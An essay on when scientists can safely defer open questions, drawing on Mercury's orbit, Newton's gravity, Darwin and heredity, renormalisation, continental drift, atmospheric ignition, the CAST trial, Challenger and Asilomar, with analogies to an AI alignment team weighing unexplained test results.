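Astronomers could give up on Vulcan without giving up on Newton. Some suggested that dust near the Sun was pulling on Mercury. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall found that gravity would produce the observed motion if it weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, but that exponent later proved inconsistent with the Moon's motion. No rule for weighing anomalies would have led anyone from Mercury's orbit to general relativity, which Einstein developed largely to reconcile gravity with his earlier work on space and time.

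Virmajoki (2023) argues in *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures* that people should judge criteria for choosing research against several possible futures of science, because each criterion accounts for only some of them. Scientists using a criterion that covered only futures in which Newton was right would have had reason to keep looking for hidden matter indefinitely.

Astronomers could be wrong about Mercury's orbit without much harm because so little depended on it. They could add the observed discrepancy to their tables as a correction and go on predicting where the planet would be. An alignment team that sets aside a small unexplained result can't assume that so little depends on it. If a model behaves strangely in one test out of a thousand, the team needs to know whether its safety argument would still hold if the behavior turned out to be general. The team can't determine that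 from the size of the anomaly or the success of past explanations.

### What a team may defer and a field may not

Peirce said that his economics would not apply to people who do research for personal distinction. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that such people may sometimes serve science better than researchers who care only about the truth.

He imagines chemists who want to discover the structure of an important molecule and can choose between two methods. If n people use method i, its chance of success is

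Pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(1 − e<sup>−kn</sup>)

where pᵢ is the chance that the method would work with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly extra people help. For simplicity, Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed. With N people altogether, and method 1 the more promising, the best number to assign to it is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k

If this exceeds N, everyone should use method 1.

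Suppose p₁ is 0.6, p₂ is 0.3 and k is 0.2. A team of three does best by putting everyone on method 1, which gives it a 27% chance of success. If a field has seven such teams and each reasons in the same way, all 21 people use method 1 and the field has a 59% chance of success. If three of the teams switch to method 2, the field's chance rises to about 80%, so the field lacks a good reason to defer method 2 even though each team on its own has one.

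The usual distinction between belief and pursuit doesn't fully remove this conflict. Kitcher points out that a researcher who wants only to hold true beliefs has a reason to both believe and pursue the better-supported theory. Working on the weaker theory makes sense for someone who cares about what the whole community will learn. He cites the few geologists who kept developing continental drift when geophysics seemed to rule it out.

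Ambition can produce a similar division of labour. Suppose everyone wants a prize for the discovery, and all users of the successful method are equally likely to win it. As method 1 becomes crowded, some people will have a better chance of winning with method 2. In the example, 16 people settle on method 1 and 5 on method 2, which gives the field about a 77% chance of success. This can fail if a method needs many people before it makes any progress, because one person gains nothing by switching alone. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can then help by moving a whole group at once.

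He derives a similar condition for rival theories. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the stronger and weaker theories are true, adding up to 1. If everyone works on the stronger theory, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If the community divides its effort and settles the dispute, it gains a smaller amount, u₂. Provided that there are enough people to give both theories a fair chance, dividing is better when

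p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

where p is the chance that the true theory will overcome its current problems. When two theories are almost equally well supported, the right-hand side is small and the community should usually divide. When nearly everyone is sure of one theory, as astronomers were of Newton's, the condition fails. Kitcher's model would therefore not have sent anyone to look for a new theory of gravity on Mercury's account, even if somebody had already proposed one.

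The benefits of dividing labour also depend on the model. Kitcher's model treats the chances of success as known, which they rarely are. *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) identifies errors in a later model by Weisberg and Muldoon and argues that that model gave no epistemic reason for scientists to divide their work.

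Even if a field knows the best division of labor, it may not be able to reach it. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* describes how hard it is to move scientists from one method to another, and recommends planning training and recruitment in advance. If the example team defers the slow method because it expects someone else to study it, it should find out who. If six other teams have made the same assumption, the teams need to agree on who will start hiring.

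## Questions that science left open and worked around

Astronomers could set Mercury's orbit aside because little depended on it. Scientists have also built theories without being able to answer questions such as what causes gravity or how offspring inherit traits. This was safe only for conclusions that did not depend on the missing answers.

### Newton and the cause of gravity

Newton's theory explains the motions of planets, moons and tides by gravity, but it does not explain how the Sun can pull on a planet across empty space. In a 1713 passage of *Principia*, Newton listed the properties of the force. It acts in proportion to the quantity of matter in a body, reaches to the body's centre, and weakens with the square of the distance. He had not been able to deduce their cause from observation, and he declined to invent one.

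His derivations do not need the cause. Kepler had found that a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and Newton proved that the force on such a planet must point towards the Sun. Kepler had also found that the square of a planet's period, T, is proportional to the cube of its distance, r. In a circular orbit the acceleration towards the centre is 4π²r/T², so

acceleration ∝ r/T² ∝ r/r³ = 1/r²

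The Moon's orbit is a check on the inverse-square law of gravity. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree is, so the Earth's gravity should be 60², or 3,600, times weaker there. An apple falls with an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared, and dividing this by 3,600 gives 0.0027. The size and period of the Moon's orbit give the same figure. None of these steps depends on what gravity is, so any cause that produced the same force would produce the same orbits.

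Gottfried Leibniz and Christiaan Huygens objected to Newton's theory of gravity because they held that one body can move another only through contact. Leibniz said that attraction across empty space would be an occult quality or a perpetual miracle. Huygens accepted that an inverse-square force holds the planets in their orbits, but thought it absurd that every particle of matter should attract every other, because he could see no mechanism for it.

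The main proposed mechanism was René Descartes's idea that whirlpools of fine matter, called vortices, carry the planets round. Newton replied in *General Scholium* that no vortex could fit two of Kepler's laws at once. For a planet to sweep out equal areas in equal times, the vortex's period would have to grow with the square of the distance from the Sun. But from one planet to the next, periods grow only with the distance to the power 3/2. At four times the distance, the vortex's period would have to be 16 times as long under the first law but 8 times as long under the second.

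Huygens's objection did affect one conclusion, about the shape of the Earth. Newton assumed that all parts of the Earth attract one another, and calculated that it is wider at the equator than at the poles by one part in 230. Huygens assumed that gravity pulls only towards the centre, and got one part in 578. The modern figure is one part in 298, which differs from Newton's mainly because the Earth is denser towards its centre than he assumed. So people could investigate whether all matter attracts without first settling why it does.

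Newton added a rule to the third edition of the *Principia* advising readers to treat what they had inferred from phenomena as true, or very nearly so, until other phenomena corrected it. General relativity corrected his theory of gravity in 1915 and explained gravity as the curvature of space and time. The wait of more than two centuries did planetary astronomy little harm, and probably no one could have found the explanation much sooner, since Einstein relied on nineteenth-century geometry and electromagnetism.

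### Darwin, heredity and the age of the Earth

Charles Darwin's *Origin of Species* (1859) argues that living things share common ancestors and that natural selection is the main cause of change. Selection can work only if offspring inherit useful differences, but Darwin admitted he did not know the laws of inheritance.

In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin published an anonymous review of *The Origin of Species*. He asked what would happen to a single animal born with a large advantage, such as twice the usual chance of surviving. He argued that it would probably die young anyway, because most animals do. If it survived, it would mate with an ordinary partner, and their offspring would on the whole be intermediate, with an advantage of about 1.5 to 1. The next generation's advantage would be 1.25 to 1, and after ten generations less than a thousandth of the original advantage would remain.

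Blending would also wear away differences that many animals share. Suppose every animal is the exact average of its parents, X and Y, and mating is random. If V is the variance, a measure of how much individuals differ, then in the next generation it is

Var((X + Y)/2) = (V + V)/4 = V/2

Under blending inheritance, half of the variation disappears every generation, so selection would soon run out of variation unless more appeared just as quickly. Some historians think later writers made blending more central to Jenkin's review than he had, because they were telling the story of how genetics solved this problem for Darwin's theory.

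Morris (1994) writes that Darwin considered Jenkin's review the most valuable critique of his book he had read. Pikaia's *Darwin e Jenkin una storia ancora in corso* (2026) quotes him telling a friend that Jenkin had given him much trouble but had been of more real use than any other reviewer. In his 1869 edition Darwin conceded that single variations would rarely last, and put more weight on small differences that many individuals share. This dealt with the risk that a single animal with a useful variation would die young, but not with blending. His own theory of heredity, which he published in 1868, wrongly held that particles from all over the body collect in the reproductive organs.

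Gregor Mendel had published the beginnings of the answer in 1866, a year before Jenkin's review. *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate* (Pellegrini, 2019) recounts the view that Mendel's contemporaries read his paper as ordinary work on hybrids. Biologists recognised its importance only in 1900. Mendel had found that parents pass on separate factors, now called genes, which do not blend. Suppose a gene has a tall version and a short one, and every plant in a field has one of each, so all are of medium height. On average, a quarter of their offspring will inherit two tall versions and a quarter two short ones. The differences in height reappear, and with random mating in a large population they persist.

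That left a puzzle about traits such as human height, which vary smoothly instead of coming in two or three types. In 1918 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that many genes, each with a small effect, would produce both smooth variation and the degree of resemblance that researchers had measured between relatives. Jenkin was still right about chance, as J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a new mutation that increases surviving offspring by 1% has only about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population. But mutations recur, and interbreeding does not dilute one that becomes common.

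The open question mattered much more to natural selection than to common descent. Darwin's ally Huxley wrote in *Darwiniana* in 1893 that fossils were sufficient evidence of evolution. But he considered the logical foundation of natural selection incomplete until breeders had produced varieties infertile with one another, and he said the causes of variation were still very obscure. From about the 1880s to the 1920s, many biologists accepted evolution but doubted that selection was its main cause, and some spent their careers on rival mechanisms that turned out to be wrong.

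Darwin had a partial answer to Jenkin but none to the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, who calculated the Earth's age from its heat. Kelvin assumed that the Earth had begun molten and had since cooled as a solid, losing heat only by conduction. The longer it had been cooling, the more slowly the temperature should rise with depth near the surface. If T is the starting temperature, G the rise in temperature per foot of depth, and κ a measure of how fast heat spreads through rock,

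age = T² ÷ (πκG²)

Kelvin's cooling model gives the Earth an age of about 98 million years if it started at 7,000 °F, its temperature rises by one degree per 50 feet of depth, and its rock has a thermal diffusivity of 400 square feet per year. In 1862 Kelvin allowed a range of 20 to 400 million years, but by 1897 he had narrowed it to 20 to 40 million. In the first edition of *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin had estimated that a single valley in southern England took 300 million years to erode, but he later removed the figure. Kelvin's estimates were also a problem for geologists, according to the Geological Society, because the slow processes they studied seemed to need far more time than he allowed.

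Darwin called Kelvin's views about the Earth's age one of his sorest troubles. In his last edition he could reply only that nobody knew how fast species change, and that many people doubted whether anyone knew enough about the Earth's interior to calculate its age. The second reply identified the weak point in Kelvin's argument, although Darwin could not have known that the error was in his favour. In 1895 Kelvin's former assistant John Perry showed that if the interior could flow, it would keep bringing heat towards the surface, and the Earth could be billions of years old. The discovery of radioactivity then gave geologists another source of heat and a way to date rocks. In *Radioactivity and Earth movements*, Holmes describes how he reversed Kelvin's method in 1915, taking the age as known and working out how radioactivity must be distributed to fit the temperatures. The accepted age is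 now about 4.5 billion years.

### Infinite answers in quantum electrodynamics

Quantum electrodynamics is the theory of how light and electrically charged particles interact. In the 1930s it gave good approximate answers, but when physicists tried to improve the approximation, the answers became infinite. One reason is that an electron interacts with its own electromagnetic field at every frequency, and the energies add up without limit.

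According to Paul Dirac's theory of the electron, the 2s and 2p states of the hydrogen atom have exactly the same energy. In 1947 Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford found that the 2s state is higher by about 1,000 megahertz in frequency units. The electron's interaction with its own field was a possible cause. But Bethe (1947), in *The Electromagnetic Shift of Energy Levels*, noted that this effect "comes out infinite in all existing theories", so physicists had always ignored it.

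Hendrik Kramers had suggested a way to remove the infinity. Physics Today's *Hans Bethe and quantum electrodynamics* recounts that Kramers could carry it out only for a simplified electron, and that Bethe did the calculation for a real hydrogen atom on a train after a conference that June.

The method is now called renormalisation. An electron in empty space also interacts with its own field, so the mass that physicists measure already includes the effect. To add it again for an electron in an atom would be to count it twice. Bethe therefore subtracted the energy that a free electron with the same average kinetic energy would get from its field. Before the subtraction, the answer grows in direct proportion to K, the highest energy of light included in the calculation. Afterwards it grows only with the logarithm of K:

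shift ≈ 136 × ln(K/E) megacycles

E is an average energy for the atom's transitions, about 240 electronvolts. Bethe had not done the relativistic calculation needed to find K, but he expected it to limit K to about the electron's rest energy, mc². With that value, ln(K/E) is 7.63 and the shift is about 1,040 megacycles. His guess did not have to be accurate, because doubling K would add only 94 megacycles, or 9%.

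Bethe also predicted that the shift in a helium ion would be about 13 times as large as in hydrogen, and later measurements confirmed this. By October 1948 physicists had a full relativistic calculation that gave 1,052 megacycles for hydrogen. The measured value is now 1,057.864, according to LibreTexts' *The Lamb Shift*.

Dirac never accepted the procedure. In the 1970s he was still objecting that mathematics allows neglecting a quantity because it is small, but not because it is infinite and unwanted. Around the same time, Kenneth Wilson explained why the procedure works. He treated a theory as reliable only up to some energy Λ and asked how whatever happens above Λ affects results at a much lower energy, E. Almost all of the effect is to change a few quantities that physicists measure anyway, such as the electron's mass and charge. The rest is typically proportional to (E/Λ)². For an electron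 at its rest energy, with unknown physics starting at a trillion electronvolts, that is less than one part in a trillion. On this account, the infinities came from applying the theory at energies where nobody had reason to trust it.

Physicists lost little by using renormalisation for 25 years before they understood it, but they lost more by ignoring the infinite shift in the 1930s. Bethe cites spectroscopic measurements from 1937 and 1938 that had already hinted at the discrepancy. Theorists had tried to explain it by forces from the nucleus, which were too weak, and by another quantum effect, which was too small and had the wrong sign. The right explanation was in a term they had been throwing away. They might not have settled the matter much sooner, though, because Lamb's measurement relied on microwave techniques from wartime radar.

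### Continental drift

Geologists made the opposite mistake with continental drift. They treated an open question as a reason to reject a conclusion that did not depend on it. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then moved apart. The coastlines of Africa and South America fit together, and many of their rocks and older fossils match. Glaciers left deposits of similar age in South Africa, India, Australia and South America, which would be very strange if those lands had always been where they are now.

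None of this evidence depends on what moved the continents. Wegener suggested causes, including the tides and a weak force that pushes continents away from the poles, but Krause (2006) quotes him calling the movement away from the poles unproven for the time being. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed that these forces were far too weak. Holmes reports that the tidal force would have to be ten billion times stronger to move the continents, and that a force that strong would stop the Earth's rotation in about a year.

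Holmes proposed a better mechanism in the late 1920s. He argued that radioactive heat drives slow currents in the rock beneath the crust, and that these carry the continents along. Jeffreys had argued that earthquake waves showed this rock to be too stiff to flow. According to Oreskes's *Continental Drift*, Holmes replied that rock can be rigid during an earthquake and still flow under a small force that lasts for millions of years. Scandinavia already provided some evidence of such flow, since it was still rising after losing the weight of its ice sheets. Most American geologists remained hostile to continental drift.

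Historians disagree about why. In the standard account, which *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* summarises, the lack of a workable mechanism was the most serious objection. Oreskes calls this explanation false. Many geologists read Holmes and thought that he had found the cause, yet the opposition continued. She attributes it to three American commitments:

- Good scientists should weigh several hypotheses against the evidence, and Wegener seemed to have started with his conclusion.
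- American geologists had made very accurate predictions of surface gravity with a model of the crust that seemed incompatible with drift.
- They interpreted the past by comparing it with the present, which would be less reliable if the continents had moved.

The gravity model is a good example of an entrenched claim. Giving it up would have meant redoing a lot of work, even though its success did not show that drift was impossible.

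According to Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* (2026), the historian Henry Frankel attributes resistance to continental drift to local geology. Most geologists worked near home and trusted people they knew, so they had little reason to take drift seriously if it solved no puzzle in their local rocks. Pellegrini thinks the dispute was part of a much older conflict between people who expect nature to be stable and people who expect it to change. He notes that Jeffreys and other prominent scientists still rejected drift in 1964, despite new evidence.

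Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener’s Continental Drift in the Thirties*, argue that the rejection was irrational. They start with a 5% probability of drift, update it on six kinds of evidence from the time, including two that count against drift, and reach 81%. That result is less secure than they suggest, because it assumes that the matching fossils had only a 10% probability if the continents had stayed still. Many geologists thought that vanished land bridges explained the fossils, and raising the 10% to 50% lowers the result to 46%. The 10% figure has some justification, since there was no independent evidence for the bridges. Even 46% would have justified much more research on drift than American geologists did.

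The most persuasive evidence came from the sea floor. In the early 1960s Harry Hess proposed that new crust forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. Because the Earth's magnetic field sometimes reverses, the spreading rock should record the reversals as matching stripes on either side of a ridge. In 1966 researchers presented measurements from the Pacific that showed this symmetry, and within about a year most American geologists had accepted that continents move.

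Geologists accepted plate tectonics before anyone had settled which forces drive the plates, which supports Oreskes's view that they had not rejected continental drift for lack of a mechanism. But Hess had removed a physical objection, because on his account the continents ride on moving rock rather than ploughing through the ocean floor. The mechanism therefore probably mattered, though less than the standard account suggests. The delay in accepting drift lasted about forty years, during which geologists catalogued fossils, earthquakes and mountain ranges without seeing how they were connected.

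### What protected the conclusions

Wegener saw the parallel with gravity. "The Newton of drift theory has not yet appeared," he wrote in 1929, in a passage reproduced by Today in Science History, and this did not worry him. Neither his argument nor Newton's used the unknown cause as a premise, and people at the time could have checked this. But Newton's evidence was stronger. His law gave exact predictions that no rival could match, while land bridges could also explain some of Wegener's evidence.

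Bethe's result was safe for a different reason. His formula includes the unknown limit K, but he could see in 1947 that the answer hardly depended on it. Common descent was safe because fossils and anatomy supported it independently of heredity, as Huxley could also see. Natural selection lacked such independent support, since animal breeding showed that selection could change a population but not that it could produce new species. Darwin was therefore partly lucky that heredity turned out as he needed.

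A missing explanation is also different from an argument that something is impossible. Nobody could show that gravity had no cause, but Jenkin, Kelvin and Jeffreys each argued that a theory could not be right. A scientist cannot just defer an argument like that, but can ask what it assumes. Kelvin and Jeffreys both assumed that rock deep in the Earth flows less than it does. Perry and Holmes questioned that assumption at the time, though neither could prove it wrong.

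Evidence for a theory is also evidence against any assumption that would make the theory impossible. Suppose a geologist is 80% confident in continental drift from rocks and fossils alone and, independently, 50% confident that the deep rock is too stiff to flow. The geologist then learns that drift is impossible if the rock is that stiff. This rules out the combination of drift and stiff rock, which had a 40% probability. Confidence in drift should fall to 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 67%, but confidence in stiff rock should fall much further, to 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or 17%. Geologists who deferred to the physicists lowered their confidence in drift but not in stiff rock.

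These four cases are a biased sample, because people remember the theories that succeeded. Astronomers who looked for Vulcan also relied on a successful theory while they waited for an answer.

The example team might find that good behaviour carries over in every test it can run and propose to rely on this without knowing why it happens. Newton also used his law of gravity without knowing its cause, but he had inferred it from the planets and mostly used it to predict planets and moons. The team would be extrapolating from tasks that people can check to tasks that they can't, where the unknown cause is most likely to matter. Wilson's work lets physicists estimate how much unknown physics could change their results. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI training, so the team can't assume that its conclusion holds whatever the cause of carry-over is.

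## Questions that could not safely wait

When Newton left the cause of gravity open, the worst likely result was a mistaken theory. But when people test a bomb, prescribe a drug or launch a spacecraft without knowing important facts, a wrong guess can kill people before anyone corrects it. Physicists in 1942 and biologists in 1974 paused to consider the danger before going ahead, while heart doctors and NASA's managers in the 1980s acted on an assumption.

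### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They were already considering whether the bomb's heat could fuse heavy hydrogen nuclei and release more energy. Nitrogen nuclei can fuse too, and air is mostly nitrogen. If the first reactions heated the neighbouring air enough to start more, fusion could spread through the whole atmosphere.

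Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough to consult his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday in Michigan. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the visit to the summer of 1942, while Nautilus puts it in July 1943. Hans Bethe meanwhile did a calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

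Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report, LA-602, in August 1946. They compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose. For each nitrogen nucleus,

gain per second = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × Q

N is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, and Q is the energy one reaction releases. σ is the cross-section, the target area one nucleus presents to another, v is their relative speed, and the brackets mean an average over all collisions. The factor of one half avoids counting each pair twice.

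The air loses energy because nuclei pass some of theirs to electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past other nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. The reaction can spread only if it produces more energy than the air loses.

Nobody had measured the reaction cross-section for nitrogen, so the three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They set it at 2 barns, roughly the full size of the nuclei (a barn is 10<sup>−24</sup> square centimetres), and assumed that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most that any common reaction would release. Even so, the nuclei would lose energy faster than they gained it at every temperature. The physicists called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. It shrank as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 just above a temperature of 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees), where each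 nucleus would gain about 1.3 MeV per microsecond and lose about 2.1.

A factor of 1.6 looks thin, since the gain is proportional to σ and a true value above 3.2 barns would have reversed the result at that temperature. However, the conclusion did not depend on that factor alone, because no bomb could make enough air that hot. The products of the most energetic reaction travel about 57 metres, so a fireball with a smaller radius would lose much of their heat. Heating the nuclei in a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take about a million times the energy of Trinity, the first nuclear test. Bethe (1946) put the temperature of the air around a bomb at about a million degrees. In a very large fireball, the X-rays would also collide with electrons and carry off more energy.

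Some of this reassurance came after the test. Konopinski and his colleagues wrote LA-602 thirteen months after Trinity, so it is only indirect evidence of what physicists had calculated beforehand. In October 1945 Teller told Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because physicists had needed to extrapolate further from known facts before Trinity. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive for the comparison. But LA-602 also ends by calling for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured the cross-section in the 1950s and found it smaller than the report had assumed, as Wiescher and Langanke recount.

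The popular story that Compton set an acceptable probability of destroying the world is poor evidence of how the physicists decided. It comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. In the passage reproduced in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance were more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly less. Horgan gives the number as one in three million, a ninth of that. According to Nautilus, it is doubtful how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe said that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that nobody had calculated a probability, because ignition was impossible.

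Either threshold would also have been hard to apply, because the calculation might have been wrong. Suppose there was one chance in 1,000 that the physicists had overlooked something important, and one in 100 that the air would ignite if they had. The risk would then be at least one in 100,000, more than three times Buck's figure, even if the calculation produced a far smaller number. Toby Ord and two colleagues made this general argument in 2010.

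The physicists had at least raised the question three years before the test, while they could still have stopped it. Bethe also limited his reassurance to bombs that people had built or conceived on paper. He wrote that a new and detailed study would be "absolutely essential" before any test of an improved bomb.

### Heartbeats as a stand-in for survival

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that begin too early in the heart's lower chambers. People who have them frequently are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppress these beats, such as encainide and flecainide, believing they would save lives. The *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* notes that they did so without verified evidence that the drugs reduced sudden deaths. The extra beats might have been a sign of a damaged heart rather than a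 cause of death, or the drugs might have done some other harm while suppressing them.

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute tested the assumption in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987, with a target of 4,400. The patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none.

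Doctors first gave each patient the drugs openly, to see whether one of them suppressed the patient's extra heartbeats. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) records that 2,309 patients had entered this phase by 30 March 1989, and that a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only these patients went on to the main trial, where they were randomly given either the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. Every patient on an active drug had therefore already responded to it as doctors intended, and the only open question was whether suppressing the extra beats kept people alive.

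In April 1989 the CAST organisers stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide because 56 of 730 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final totals as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
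|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Over an average of ten months, 8.3% of patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The investigators could not explain how the drugs had caused the extra deaths. They kept testing a third drug, moricizine, until 1991, and stopped early after 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest in the first two weeks of treatment, compared with 3 of 660 without it.

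An individual doctor could hardly have noticed the harm. Among 20 such patients, a doctor would expect 1.7 deaths in ten months with the drugs and 0.7 without them, and each death would look like a result of the heart disease. Doctors who deferred the question were relying on a guess they could not check.

People knew at the time that the link between suppressing extra beats and survival was unproven, though they could not have been expected to know that the drugs were deadly. The pilot study had been encouraging, and the result surprised the trial's own safety board. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, recounts research by the philosopher Bennett Holman on how the link came to seem settled. The US drug regulator and the manufacturers held a conference to decide whether new drugs had to reduce deaths or only extra beats. The cardiologist who led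 the expert panel had the companies' support, and most speakers favoured the extra-beats test, which was cheaper. Several of the regulator's staff acknowledged that suppressing extra beats did not guarantee a benefit, but the agency accepted the test anyway. Leefmann assumes Holman's history is correct for the sake of argument and does not check it. If it is correct, the experts had raised the question, and the companies helped to make their disagreement look like agreement.

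There had also been a warning in a trial that began in 1980, in which nine patients on a related drug, lorcainide, died, compared with one on placebo. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* gives the group sizes as 48 and 47, and reports that severe irregular heartbeats were much rarer among surviving patients on the drug, so by the usual measure it had worked. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, the investigators put the deaths down to chance, the manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the results stayed unpublished until 1993. Ten deaths could not have established whether the drug was killing patients, but they would have been a good reason to begin a larger trial sooner.

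Doctors may since have made the opposite mistake. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that they extended CAST's result to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial did not study. The CAST investigators had said in 1989 that they did not know whether the result applied to other patients.

For the example team, good behaviour on checkable tasks is a stand-in of the same kind.

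### Challenger's O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, 73 seconds after launch, and all seven crew members died. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, found that hot gas had leaked through a joint in the right booster rocket. Two rubber O-rings should have sealed the joint. Engineers had been finding problems with the joint's design for almost nine years.

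| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–1979 | Pressure opened the joint slightly instead of closing it, and some NASA engineers called the design unacceptable | Kept the design |
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a ring on the second flight | Continued flying |
| December 1982 – March 1983 | The second ring might not seal once the joint had opened | Reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule requiring one |
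| February 1984 | Rings had eroded on the tenth flight | Accepted erosion up to a calculated limit |
| January 1985 | Gas had blown past rings in two joints after a launch at 53°F (12°C) | Accepted the risk |
| April – July 1985 | A main ring in a nozzle joint had failed to seal, and its backup had eroded | Put a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

The Rogers Commission found that NASA and the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. Managers were reassured because the worst erosion had gone only about a third of the way to failure, which they called a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, objected that the designers had not expected the rings to erode at all. Erosion therefore showed that the engineers did not understand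 the joint, and they could not use a margin calculated from past erosion to predict how bad the next case would be. The factor of 1.6 in LA-602 was smaller but more meaningful, because the physicists had calculated it from deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how the reaction worked.

The shuttle's run of 24 successful flights was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If each launch had a 4% chance of disaster, there would still be about a 38% chance of a run that long.

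The evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast was far colder. The engineers could not prove that cold had caused the earlier O-ring damage, since O-rings had also been damaged at 75°F, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The senior officials who made the final decision did not know about this advice or the O-rings' recent history, and the Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

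The Rogers Commission later plotted the damage against temperature in two ways. The seven flights with damaged rings were spread between 53°F and 75°F, with no obvious pattern. Adding the undamaged flights showed that damage was more common at low temperatures. All four launches at 63°F or below had caused damage, compared with 3 of 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose the comparison after the accident. But the data existed before the accident, and the undamaged flights were as informative as the damaged ones.

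The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent ten years studying the Challenger records and rejected the common conclusion that managers under pressure had knowingly risked the crew's lives, according to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her 1996 book. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, calls that explanation amoral calculation, in which self-interest, economics or politics distort people's weighing of costs and benefits so much that they intentionally do wrong.

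Her own explanation is the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found a departure from what they expected, analysed it, and judged it tolerable. It then became part of what they expected, so only something worse would count as a departure next time. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that their repeated fixes seemed to work, because the shuttle kept coming back.

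A reviewer of Vaughan's book accepted much of this but objected that she relied too heavily on showing that people had followed NASA's rules, since people can follow rules and still act wrongly. The Rogers Commission was harsher than Vaughan. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, the commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Not everyone had come to see the erosion as normal, either. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo that a failure could cost lives. Vaughan's account therefore explains the years of gradual acceptance better than it explains the evening before the launch, when engineers objected and managers overruled them.

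A written signpost might have helped. If NASA had recorded before the first flight that any erosion would reopen the question of the joint's design, managers would have had to revisit it in 1981. They could still have waived the rule, as they waived others, but they would have had to openly abandon their original expectation.

### The pause in recombinant DNA research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread, and he postponed the experiment.

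In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. The first kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and the second joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The scientists admitted the danger was only potential. But an escaped organism might be impossible to recall, while a delay of a few months would do little harm.

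About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. They sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each category to a level of containment. Low-risk work needed little more than good laboratory practice, while the riskiest permitted work needed sealed laboratories. They also proposed using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that safety would not depend entirely on people following procedures. A few experiments remained off limits, including those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

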